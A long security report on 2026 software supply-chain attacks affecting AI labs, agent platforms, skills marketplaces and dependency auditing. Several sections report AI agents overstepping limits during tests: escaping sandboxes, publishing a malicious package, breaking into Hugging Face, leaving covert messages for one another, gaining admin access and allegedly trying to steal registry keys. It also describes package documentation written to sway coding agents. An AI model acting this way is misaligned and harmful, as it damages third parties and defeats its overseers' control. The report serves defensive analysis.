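Oligo also found a dangerous piece of code in several inference servers, the programs that load a model's weights and answer requests. The code loaded data from the network in a way that could run instructions hidden in that data. In November 2025 Oligo traced it through software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft and through the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. Programmers had copied it from one project to another, sometimes leaving a comment that named the source. Oligo reported the flaw, not attacks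 that used it. This copying makes defense harder because fixing the original does not fix the copies, and the copied code does not appear in a list of the packages a program depends on.

### Keys stolen from hosted services

Many deployers pay another company to run their agents, which spares them the work of patching a server but still requires them to hand over their keys. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted nine such platforms that disclosed breaches in October 2026 and had added three more by 3 November. The reported causes varied, from stolen credentials at Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI to a weakness in the build system at Railway, and no single flaw or dependency connected the breaches. The common target was environment variables, especially keys to AI models.

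OpenCode, which makes a popular coding agent, lost keys stored in its Console, a service that lets a team share AI models without showing each member the provider's key, much as a gateway does. On 16 October someone entered an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack affected 1.4% of Console users, whose stored provider keys may have been exposed. The breach did not involve the coding agent. OpenCode connected the theft with distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, but has not said who was responsible.

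Two weeks later the hosting company Northflank told customers to assume that intruders had decrypted all their environment variables. According to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), Northflank made a first network fix only 19 minutes after Wiz alerted it at 11:43 UTC. Customers nevertheless reported that strangers had used their AI keys. At the time, Northflank had not disclosed how the attackers got in, which providers' keys they had used or how many customers were affected, as KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) also noted.

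Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks and agents for other companies, disclosed a similar breach on 1 November. Allam (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, confirmed that an attacker had reached some customer organisations' environment variables and that the company had blocked the method used. In this short notice, he did not explain the method or say whether anyone had misused the keys.

A breach at WorkOS, which sells login software to other businesses, came to light at the same time, but it involved the theft of customer contact details, sales records and excerpts from support conversations rather than AI keys. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes it to an AI agent that a security researcher was testing with ARTEX, an open-source attack tool. The agent escaped its test environment and found an internal WorkOS tool that should not have been on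 the public internet and accepted a predictable password meant for development. WorkOS noticed on 30 October, five days after the agent first got in. The researcher came forward and confirmed deleting the data.

Wiz investigated what happened to one stolen key. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested it with a single request to a Claude model. For four days they did little more than check that it still worked. Then they made about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and about 90% succeeded. Read and McCarthy think thieves can now easily make money this way because there is a market for stolen AI access.

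Railway said that thieves used its customers' keys to run up $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges (eSecurity Planet, *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges*, 2026). Zeabur decided to close down because of its breach. A breach at one supplier can also affect another. Notion reported exposed third-party keys after the break-in at Fireworks AI (Gonzales, *Notion Breach Fallout*, 2026). By 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati had counted twenty further related incidents since the end of October (*Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, 2026). Wiz, which sells protection against such attacks, judged the incidents to be related, but the affected companies made the individual disclosures.

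### Are these just old web-security errors?

Web programmers knew about missing login checks and SQL injection long before anyone built an AI agent, so one could reasonably argue that most of the flaws described here have nothing to do with agents.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They searched GitHub's public database of security advisories for terms related to language models and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. Under the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of programming mistakes, the most common label was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. One of the deserialization cases was in vLLM. They found no new kind of coding mistake specific to language models. About two-thirds of the flaws were rated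 high or critical in severity, and about a fifth had no fix when they collected the data.

This supports the sceptic, but somewhat less than it seems to. Most entries on the standard list are older than language models, and people who file an advisory choose from that list, so they will nearly always find an old label that fits. The label describes the mistake in the code but leaves out whether an attacker could reach it by talking to a model.

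The researchers took a random sample of 100 advisories about AI packages and the software commonly used with them. Two people independently sorted each one using a list of ten AI risks from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance. They put 44 under supply chain, 20 under excessive agency (giving a model more power than it should have) and 18 under prompt injection, in which an attacker's text changes what the model does. The supply chain heading covers ordinary flaws in outside tools and plugins as well as poisoned packages. The 37 advisories that fell under more than one heading are more telling. In some of these, a stranger's text could influence the model, the program failed to check the model's output, and the output reached something that could run commands.

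Wang and colleagues used a program to analyse the source code of 5,399 agent programs and found 238 risky paths from a prompt to a powerful tool. Even if each path was in a different program, under 5% of the programs had one. The analysis did not run the code, so it identified paths that the programs permit, and a real model might never take some of them.

Callahan describes two flaws in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel framework that could let an attacker take control of the machine running it with a crafted prompt. Three of the four Langflow flaws in Lahav's research had nothing to do with AI, and he found them by treating Langflow as an ordinary website. The fourth involved a feature that lets a chatbot search a collection of documents. It came from an old error in how programs unpack files, but the chatbot made the error easier to exploit because it could repeat secret material to anyone who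 asked.

The sceptic is mostly right about the attacks seen so far. Every Langflow flaw in the table is of a type that web programmers would have understood twenty years ago, and the flaws that depend on a model's behaviour are known mainly from research rather than from attacks. Requiring a login by default and keeping these servers off the public internet would have prevented many of the attacks.

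But the old errors are harder to design out of agent software. Langflow can't refuse to run code from its visitors, as an online shop can, without giving up much of what people use it for, so its operators depend on the login and the isolation around the code to work every time.

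## Packages and add-ons that AI agents choose or publish

Coding agents now choose some packages themselves. An agent fixing a program may install one without its user finding out until later, if at all.

Agents install packages sooner than people do, which removes the usually unnoticed protection of waiting. Malicious packages often stay in a registry for only an hour or two, so a developer who updates the following week usually misses them. An agent that fetches the newest version at the start of each task is more likely to install one before the registry removes it. Agents also increase the number of installs, because one developer can run several agents at once and each may set up a fresh environment for every task.

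The bigger change is probably in how packages are chosen. A developer might ask a colleague or stick with a package the team already uses, while an agent relies largely on text such as documentation, search results, error messages and bug reports. Persuasive documentation works on people too, but wording that sways one copy of a model will often sway the other copies, while developers differ from one another.

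### Skills and tool connectors

Agents also use add-ons made specially for them, such as skills, which are packages that teach an agent to do a particular job. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical skill as a file of instructions in ordinary language, often with scripts and a list of outside packages. A travel skill, for example, might explain when to search for flights and include a program that does the searching. The agent reads the instructions every time it uses the skill, and the scripts run with the user's access rights.

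Tool connectors, which the Model Context Protocol calls servers, link an agent to an outside service such as a calendar or a database. Each connector gives the agent a written description of its tools, and the model relies on that description to decide which tool to use and how.

Skills and connectors are dependencies like any other, but part of what they do depends on written instructions rather than code. If a skill's instructions recommend downloading and running a program from a website, an agent may do so even if the skill contains no script that would. More than half of the skills that Li and colleagues collected contained no executable code.

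### How many skills are risky

Li and colleagues examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public marketplace, as of March 2026. The skills came from 17,130 authors. The researchers looked for accidental flaws, not deliberately malicious skills. They scanned the skills automatically, then reviewed 3,428 of the flagged cases by hand. The percentages in the table are shares of all the skills on ClawHub.

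| Weakness | Found in ordinary packages too? | Skills affected | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an outside package with a known flaw | Yes | 1,555 (3.2%) | Automatic comparison with a vulnerability database |
| Uses such a package, and the agent's input can reach the flaw | Yes | 47 (0.1%) | Manual review |
| The skill's own script can run an attacker's text as a command | Yes | 315 (0.6%) | Manual review |
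| The written instructions recommend a risky way of installing software | No | About 910 (1.9%) | Estimate, partly from manual samples |
| Prints a password or key where the model will read it | No | 22 (under 0.1%) | Manual review |

Scans for outdated packages can overstate the risk. Only 3,128 skills listed their outside packages in a way that the researchers could check, and 49.6% of those used at least one package version with a known flaw. But most of these flaws were in packages that the skill never loaded when it ran, or in functions that it never called.

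In 78% of the affected skills, at least one flaw was already public when the author published the skill, and a fixed version nearly always existed. In npm, by contrast, most flaws come to light after developers have adopted the package. One cause was that authors carelessly pinned packages to exact versions. Five authors had copied lists of everything installed on a computer, and these lists accounted for 86% of the vulnerable Python versions pinned this way. Six months later, authors had removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of the cases that the researchers could recheck, although they had updated more than half of the affected skills.

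A conventional scan would mostly miss risky installation advice in skills' instruction files. Li and colleagues estimated that about 910 skills had such advice there, compared with about 40 that had it in their installer scripts. The advice has no effect until an agent follows it, so these skills are less dangerous than the same number with a malicious installer.

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent uses a skill on material from a stranger. They gave an agent 200 of the skills their scan had flagged for unsafe scripts, together with content containing a harmless stand-in for an attack. The agent ran the planted text with 97 of the skills. In 95 of those cases, it did so through its own command tool before the skill had started. Of the 97 skills, 56 had no real flaw in their scripts. The planted text reached a flaw in the skill in only 10 cases.

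Replacing the agent's command tool with a more restricted one prevented most of these attacks, while repairing the flaws in the skills' scripts would have prevented few. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may well be harder to fool. In a pilot, the larger GPT-4o refused text that was obviously code but passed along text that looked like an ordinary value.

Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET checked 900,000 skills in public repositories for malicious ones. During the first half of 2026, the number ESET considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to more than 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000. By the later figures, roughly 3% of the skills were suspicious and 0.3% were malicious. The malicious count is more useful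 because Palmer does not give ESET's test for "suspicious". Some of the increase may reflect growth in the number of skills.

There is less evidence about tool connectors. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, mentions research by the company Island that found more than 800 code repositories posing as skills or MCP servers. The count doesn't separate skills from MCP servers or show how many agents or people installed them.

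### PromptMink

In April 2026 the security company ReversingLabs published research on PromptMink, a campaign in which attackers wrote package documentation to persuade AI coding assistants. In one case, a coding agent based on Claude Opus added a malicious dependency to a cryptocurrency trading project. In *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan of ReversingLabs writes that the attackers had made the documentation more convincing to an AI assistant than to a human developer. ReversingLabs ties the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group.

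ReversingLabs sells tools for inspecting software, so it has a commercial interest in findings like this. Vuksan also describes only one project in which an agent added the package, and he does not compare how often agents and people chose it. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much the wording mattered.

Even so, PromptMink differs from the attacks on LiteLLM because it uses documentation aimed at a model, which only works if a model reads it. This gives some support to Chen and colleagues' view that agents have a security problem of their own.

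### A Claude model publishes a malicious package

AI companies test how well their models can break into computer systems, partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In 2026 several of these tests affected real systems, and in some tests the agents themselves published harmful packages.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to find a secret inside a made-up company's network. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had built the test, Anthropic wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. Claude found a document with instructions for the company's staff to install a package that did not exist, and it published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI.

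Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic mentions other automated scanners too, so fewer than 15 people may have chosen the package.

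In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In September, Anthropic revised this view and disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It now thinks Mythos 5 acted recklessly and showed biased reasoning by explaining away strong evidence that the internet was real. When researchers re-ran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model generally continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

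The revision matters to anyone who deliberately gives agents internet access. Cutting the connection would have prevented this incident, but many working agents need one. In a simulated copy of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, and its released models have safeguards that the tests left out.

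### The dispute over RubyGems

RubyGems, the main package registry for the programming language Ruby, received more than 2,000 unusual packages on 11 and 12 May 2026. It stopped new sign-ups for four days and removed more than 500 packages as malicious. The packages' purpose puzzled security companies, because many of them collected public information from British local government websites.

In September, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of the package names contained "oai", but anyone could have chosen such names. A better clue came from a little-known German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the packages accessed 49 of the same files as the agents on the wiki, and retrieved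 them by the same methods. Simon Willison (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the researchers' report, found this overlap the most convincing part of the case.

OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said this was "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". Kitts and colleagues, however, say that the agents ran code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a documentation site, and tried to steal other users' RubyGems keys through a previously unknown flaw. The Pioneer's *OpenAI agents linked to RubyGems abuse campaign, researchers say* (2026) reports that at least six packages tried this.

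Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI described what the tasks were for and the researchers described how the agents went about them. An agent could have tried to steal a key to finish a harmless task. OpenAI did not address the alleged attempts at theft in its short statement, and the researchers had only the public packages, so they could not see the agents' reasoning.

Nobody has shown that the agents obtained any keys. RubyGems found no evidence that they had, and could not establish whether AI agents had made the packages. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026), on a flaw that exposed users' keys, also reports no sign of misuse but notes that the surviving access logs do not go back far. According to the researchers, OpenAI had never told RubyGems that its agents were involved. In mid-September OpenAI said it was still investigating.

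### When the package service is the weak point

The most serious of the 2026 incidents began with a service meant to keep agents away from the internet. Many companies run a package proxy or registry mirror, an internal service that fetches packages from public registries and stores copies. Machines that use it do not need their own internet access, and the company can check packages before anyone installs them.

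OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, during a test of their hacking abilities. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install packages through a proxy, which had a previously unknown flaw. After reaching the internet, the models searched Hugging Face's systems for answers to the test. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion.

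OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests why the models went so far. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and most of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. The agents communicated through the package service, where they had found a way to leave messages. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

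OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop this. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was leaving messages and that there had been some forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a later outage of the package service did not know how significant this was. In early July, they removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service with tighter access controls and restarted the tests. The rebuilt service also failed, and agents were soon back on the internet.

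The failure of the rebuilt service suggests that fixing known flaws in a proxy is not enough when capable agents can keep looking for new ones. A proxy is hard to secure because it has to accept requests from machines the company does not trust while staying connected to the outside. As Vuksan points out, people trusted OpenAI's proxy because it was supposed to be there. A lab that relies on a proxy therefore has to patch it, limit its permissions and watch its traffic as closely as it would for any other security barrier, and plan for its failure. OpenAI has since added controls intended to keep one compromised service from opening a route to the internet or to other internal networks.

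Even a secure proxy can deliver a malicious package. If it copies a malicious release during the hour the release is public, it may keep serving its copy after the registry deletes the original, until someone removes that copy too.

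## What the attacks reached at AI labs

In 2026, malicious packages ran on systems belonging to OpenAI, the French lab Mistral AI and the training-data supplier Mercor. All three have published short accounts of what happened. Criminals claimed to have stolen far more from Mistral and Mercor than either company confirmed.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's first incident came through Axios, a general-purpose library that programs use to request data over the web. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that Axios is downloaded more than 100 million times a week. On 31 March an attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated job at the company downloaded and ran one of them. The job helped sign OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT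 and the coding tool Codex, and had access to their signing certificate. Someone who stole the certificate could try to pass off malware as an OpenAI app.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not copied the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job ran the malware and loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until 8 May to update their apps. The company blamed its own configuration of the job, which referred to an outside component by a label that could be pointed at different code. TeamPCP had exploited the same weakness in Trivy 12 days earlier. The job also had no waiting period before it accepted new package versions.

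After the Axios incident, OpenAI sped up the introduction of waiting periods and other controls, but it introduced them in phases and had not finished when the TanStack attack came on 11 May. OpenAI says that the two infected employee devices did not yet have the new settings, and that those settings would have blocked the download. This is quite believable, because a waiting period is meant to block brand-new releases like this one.

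The code repositories that the attackers entered contained certificates for signing OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI did not say whether these were among the stolen credentials, but it replaced them, so Mac users had to update again by 12 June. OpenAI had been due to revoke the certificate from the Axios incident on 8 May, three days before the TanStack attack put its replacement at risk. Keeping certificates in code repositories increased the risk, because an intruder with one programmer's access could reach them without breaking into the signing system.

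OpenAI found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials or returned later. It published this finding about two days after the attack, which is early for a firm conclusion. LiteLLM's first explanation of its October breach, for example, turned out to be wrong. But OpenAI had hired an outside forensics firm and had already replaced every credential in the affected repositories, which would have limited what a thief could do with the old ones.

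Different groups were probably responsible for the two incidents. SecurityWeek reports that experts attributed the Axios attack to North Korean hackers, and Datadog Security Labs (2026) judged "with reasonable confidence" that it was unrelated to the campaign by TeamPCP, the group linked to the TanStack attack. Both groups poisoned libraries that a huge number of companies use, so neither needed to single out OpenAI.

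### Mistral AI

The TanStack attack, which included a worm (a program that spreads by itself), also reached Mistral. According to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the incident involved one developer's device and led to malicious versions of the company's packages on npm and PyPI. Customers install Mistral's packages so that their programs can use its models.

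The nine malicious npm versions failed because they relied on a missing file. The PyPI version, which was available for about three hours, stole credentials from Linux machines as soon as a program loaded it. Mistral told anyone who had installed it to replace every secret accessible from the machine.

GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), a security advisory, notes that no source code or pipeline run matched the malicious PyPI version. The upload had bypassed Mistral's normal release pipeline, as in the March attack on LiteLLM. Mistral was already using Trusted Publishing, which LiteLLM has used since March. Trusted Publishing doesn't cancel a project's existing publishing tokens, so a forgotten token is one possible explanation. Mistral's advisory does not explain how the upload happened.

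Agent frameworks often install AI companies' packages to connect to their models, so malware in a lab's package can spread to the frameworks and then to everyone who uses them. LiteLLM was not affected in this case because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing Mistral's package. If it had used the package, the malware might have got into gateways that hold keys for dozens of other providers.

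What the attackers took from Mistral itself is harder to establish. The company's advisory reports no impact on its infrastructure. But TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* cites a statement in which Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system. Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were safe. The two statements can both be true if Mistral does not count the code management system as infrastructure, but the attack would have seemed less serious to a customer who read only the advisory.

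TeamPCP claimed to have taken much more. It offered to sell about 450 Mistral repositories, totaling five gigabytes, for $25,000, and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them within a week. It said they contained code for training, fine-tuning and testing models. TechRadar reports the theft as fact, but Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* notes that the post included no files to download and no technical proof. The post did list plausible repository names, such as "mistral-inference-internal", but an intruder can see repository names without copying the repositories.

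Mistral probably lost some code, but nobody outside the company has shown how much or how important it was. Neither outlet mentions model weights among the items for sale, and Mistral already publishes the weights of many of its models.

### Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all been customers. A breach at Mercor could therefore affect several competing labs, even if nobody broke into the labs.

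The malicious LiteLLM release of 24 March was on PyPI for only about 40 minutes. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, states that the malware let an intruder into some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. Removing a bad package stops new infections, but it does nothing about credentials the malware has already sent to the attacker. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly. Six days is a long time for a thief to have, however, and Mercor later listed round-the-clock monitoring among its improvements, so it may not have had that in March. (The letter also calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", perhaps confusing it with Trivy.)

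Mercor confirmed the incident at the end of March. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called Mercor the first organisation to acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign. By then Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, had said it had Mercor's data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data, although researchers at Wiz believed Lapsus$ and TeamPCP had begun working together.

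Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The article presents the total as Mercor's finding, but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. The Record described the gang's claim as only "hundreds of gigabytes". Lapsus$ published samples, which appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest the gang had some real material, but they can't confirm the total.

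Mercor (2026) announced the results of its investigation on 25 June but did not say how many people were affected. It said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it knew of no fraudulent use. An early lawsuit put the number of people exposed at more than 40,000, or about 0.8% of the experts, so Mercor and the plaintiff may not disagree much about the scale. Other plaintiffs have accused Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the data with clients, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

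In April, Wired reported that the Mercor breach might have exposed how the company's AI lab customers choose and label data and what they were trying to teach their models. This information could be more valuable to a competitor than the data itself. For example, instructions for marking a model's answers show what a lab considers a good answer and which skills it is working on. Halborn, a security company, warns that knowing how a lab collects its data might also make it easier for someone to poison that data.

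In June, Mercor said the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms. This makes a wholesale leak of the labs' methods less likely, but Mercor didn't say what customer information was affected. Even a small amount could matter, since a set of marking instructions may be only a few pages long. Mercor had given each customer the findings that concerned it, so the labs presumably know more than the public. OpenAI said in April that it was investigating but had not paused its projects, and Anthropic had not publicly commented on its exposure.

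Meta reacted most strongly. It paused its work with Mercor in April and later ended it after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. Mercor seems to have kept most of its business. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July, when Mercor was in talks to raise money at twice its October valuation. The other labs may have stayed because they learned that they had lost little, or because they needed Mercor's experts too much to leave.

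### Anthropic

Anthropic had two widely reported exposures in spring 2026, neither of them an attack through an agent framework. In one, it accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, in an npm package. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) lists this exposure alongside the Mercor breach but notes that it was not a hack.

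Separately, Davies (2026) reports that members of a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor. Anthropic had held the model back because of its hacking abilities. Martindale (2026) connects the access with a chain of breaches at third parties, and Halborn (2026) discusses it in an account of the Mercor breach, so the LiteLLM attack may have indirectly helped the forum members get in. The reports describe people using the model, not obtaining a copy of its weights.

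### No public theft of frontier weights

As of early December 2026, there is no public case of anyone stealing a frontier lab's weights through an agent framework, a gateway or another developer tool. Weights have leaked in other ways, and two such leaks seem to have started with people who already had legitimate access. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older Mistral model.

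The lack of reports that a frontier model was stolen is stronger evidence against theft by some attackers than by others. TeamPCP and Lapsus$ make money by advertising what they have stolen, and TeamPCP advertised Mistral's code for only $25,000. If either group had obtained a frontier model, it would very likely have said so.

The people behind TeamPCP may also have had modest resources. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the two alleged members arrested in Australia are 21 and 23 years old. According to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*, the charges against the younger man include dealing with criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more. No court has tested the allegations yet. If they are right, a small criminal group got into systems at two AI labs without targeting them, which suggests that a stronger attacker could do the same without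 much difficulty.

Government spies, by contrast, would have strong reason to keep a theft secret, because stolen weights are worth more while the victim doesn't know. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that attackers like these haven't stolen any.

A lab may also know about a theft and not announce it. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no government ties. The public learned of the breach from the press in 2024. The hacker apparently got no training data or algorithms, and a company might feel more pressure to disclose the loss of a model. Still, outsiders can't assume they would hear about a theft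 within a year.

Incidents at AI labs sometimes become public because an outside victim discloses them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face went public first, and its co-founder later said in a post quoted by DW that the company had suspected a frontier lab. Copying a lab's model weights leaves no outside victim, so if a thief used the copy privately, the lab might be the only one able to notice.

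Model weights are large enough that copying them should produce a noticeable transfer, but size alone is not much protection. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. If Lapsus$'s claim about Mercor is even roughly true, someone moved four terabytes out of an AI company in about six days. That is about eight megabytes a second, which an ordinary office internet connection can sustain. A frontier lab should watch the machines that hold its weights far more closely than Mercor watched its interview recordings, so the comparison does not show that a lab would miss such a transfer.

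In the published incident that came closest to a lab's research systems, OpenAI's own agents, not outside attackers, gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. This happened during the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI has not reported that the agents copied any model weights.

### Agent frameworks or all developer tools?

These incidents provide little evidence that agent frameworks are the main weak point at AI labs. OpenAI's two incidents and Mistral's began with web libraries unrelated to agents. Only Mercor's began with agent software, and Mercor is a supplier.

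GitHub had a similar breach. In May, after TeamPCP offered GitHub's source code for sale, the company said it was investigating unauthorised access to its internal repositories, according to The Hacker News (2026). It had no evidence that customers' repositories were affected. CPO Magazine traces the breach to a tampered version of Nx Console, an add-on for a popular code editor with more than two million installations. The tampered version was available only briefly, but the editor updates its add-ons automatically. OpenAI runs automated jobs on GitHub, as the Axios incident showed, so a deeper breach of GitHub could have affected AI labs.

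The comparison may be unfair to web libraries. Programmers download Axios about 2,400 times as often as Microsoft Agent Framework, so even if both were equally easy to poison, an attack on Axios would harm far more companies. Labs may also use fewer outside agent tools than their customers do. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own agent toolkits, and a lab that mostly uses its own models has less need for a gateway to other companies' models. Attackers may therefore have had fewer chances to enter a lab through a framework. So few incidents are on record that one new case could change the comparison.

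The objection is partly persuasive, but it only explains why framework attacks on labs are missing from the record, not why frameworks would be more dangerous. The stronger argument for treating agent software separately concerns what an attacker can reach after getting in. An attacker who compromises a web library on a programmer's laptop can reach whatever that programmer can, which at OpenAI included signing certificates. If a deployer runs one busy gateway, the provider keys stored there may well make it the deployer's most valuable target.

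The evidence indicates that attackers can get into a lab through any developer tool that runs where valuable credentials are, whether or not it is an agent framework. A lab that guarded its agent frameworks carefully but paid less attention to its web libraries, editor add-ons and build jobs would have missed the software behind both of OpenAI's incidents. Because a lab has thousands of such tools and can't examine them all with equal care, it makes more sense to start with what each machine can reach than with whether its software has anything to do with AI.

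## Dependency auditing: what each check catches and misses

Dependency auditing means checking the outside software that a program needs. A computer can do some checks in a few seconds, such as listing every package in a product, while others need a person to read code. No lab or deployer can read everything it installs, so most auditing is automatic.

Much of the risk comes from the number of dependencies. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 200 dependencies and attackers have a 0.1% chance per year of compromising each one, independently of the others. The chance that they compromise at least one in a year is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Many programs have more dependencies. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) sampled popular JavaScript projects on GitHub and found a median of 848 indirect dependencies, counting build and test tools. With 848 dependencies, the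 same calculation gives about 57%.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, though, because one stolen credential often gives attackers access to the next project. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a single campaign that hit the security scanner Trivy on 19 March, continued with an npm worm and KICS, another security scanner, and reached LiteLLM on 24 March and the telnyx package on 27 March. Makari's *Over 140 Popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack* reports that in June an attacker took over one maintainer's account and republished 141 packages belonging to Mastra, an agent framework, within 45 minutes.

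If 20 people each control ten of the 200 packages, and each person's account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of any compromise drops to about 2%. The expected number of compromised packages is still 0.2 a year, because an attacker who takes over one account gets ten packages. Account thefts that spread between projects also raise each package's risk well above its usual level while a campaign lasts. The 18% estimate could therefore be too high or too low, and a company should plan for several bad packages arriving together.

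### Component inventories

A component inventory, or software bill of materials (SBOM), is a machine-readable list of all the software inside a product. A tool reads the project's dependency files or the finished product and lists each component's name and version. This takes little work, but someone has to repeat it for every release or the list goes out of date.

An inventory doesn't show whether any component is harmful. It is most useful after an incident, when a company needs to know quickly which of its programs contain the bad package. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Log4j, a logging library in which researchers found a severe flaw in 2021. Log4j was up to twelve layers deep in some programs' dependencies, so many of the affected companies had never chosen it. People who got LiteLLM through a plugin in March hadn't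 chosen it either.

Inventories also usually omit code that programmers copied by hand from another project, like the dangerous code that Oligo traced through several inference servers. An inventory made before release can't include what an agent installs later. Agent skills are especially hard to inventory because most don't declare dependencies. Li and colleagues found that under 7% of the skills on ClawHub had dependency files that their scanner could use.

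### Vulnerability scanners

A vulnerability scanner compares the packages in a program with a database of published flaws and lists the matches. This is the easiest way for an operator of Langflow or a LiteLLM gateway to learn that the installed version needs an update.

The scan takes little effort, but somebody has to go through the results. Li and colleagues found that only 44% of their dependency alerts concerned a package that the skill loaded when it ran, and far fewer involved a flaw that an agent's input could reach. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to be certain whether a program ever runs the vulnerable code. Treating every alert as urgent will waste a lot of a team's time, and after seeing mostly false alarms, the team may start to ignore the real ones.

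A scanner that checks dependencies against published advisories can't flag a malicious release until somebody has reported it, and by then the registry has usually removed the package. The scan is still worth running afterwards. PyPI published an advisory on the March versions of LiteLLM, so a company could learn from a later scan that it had installed one and needed to replace its credentials.

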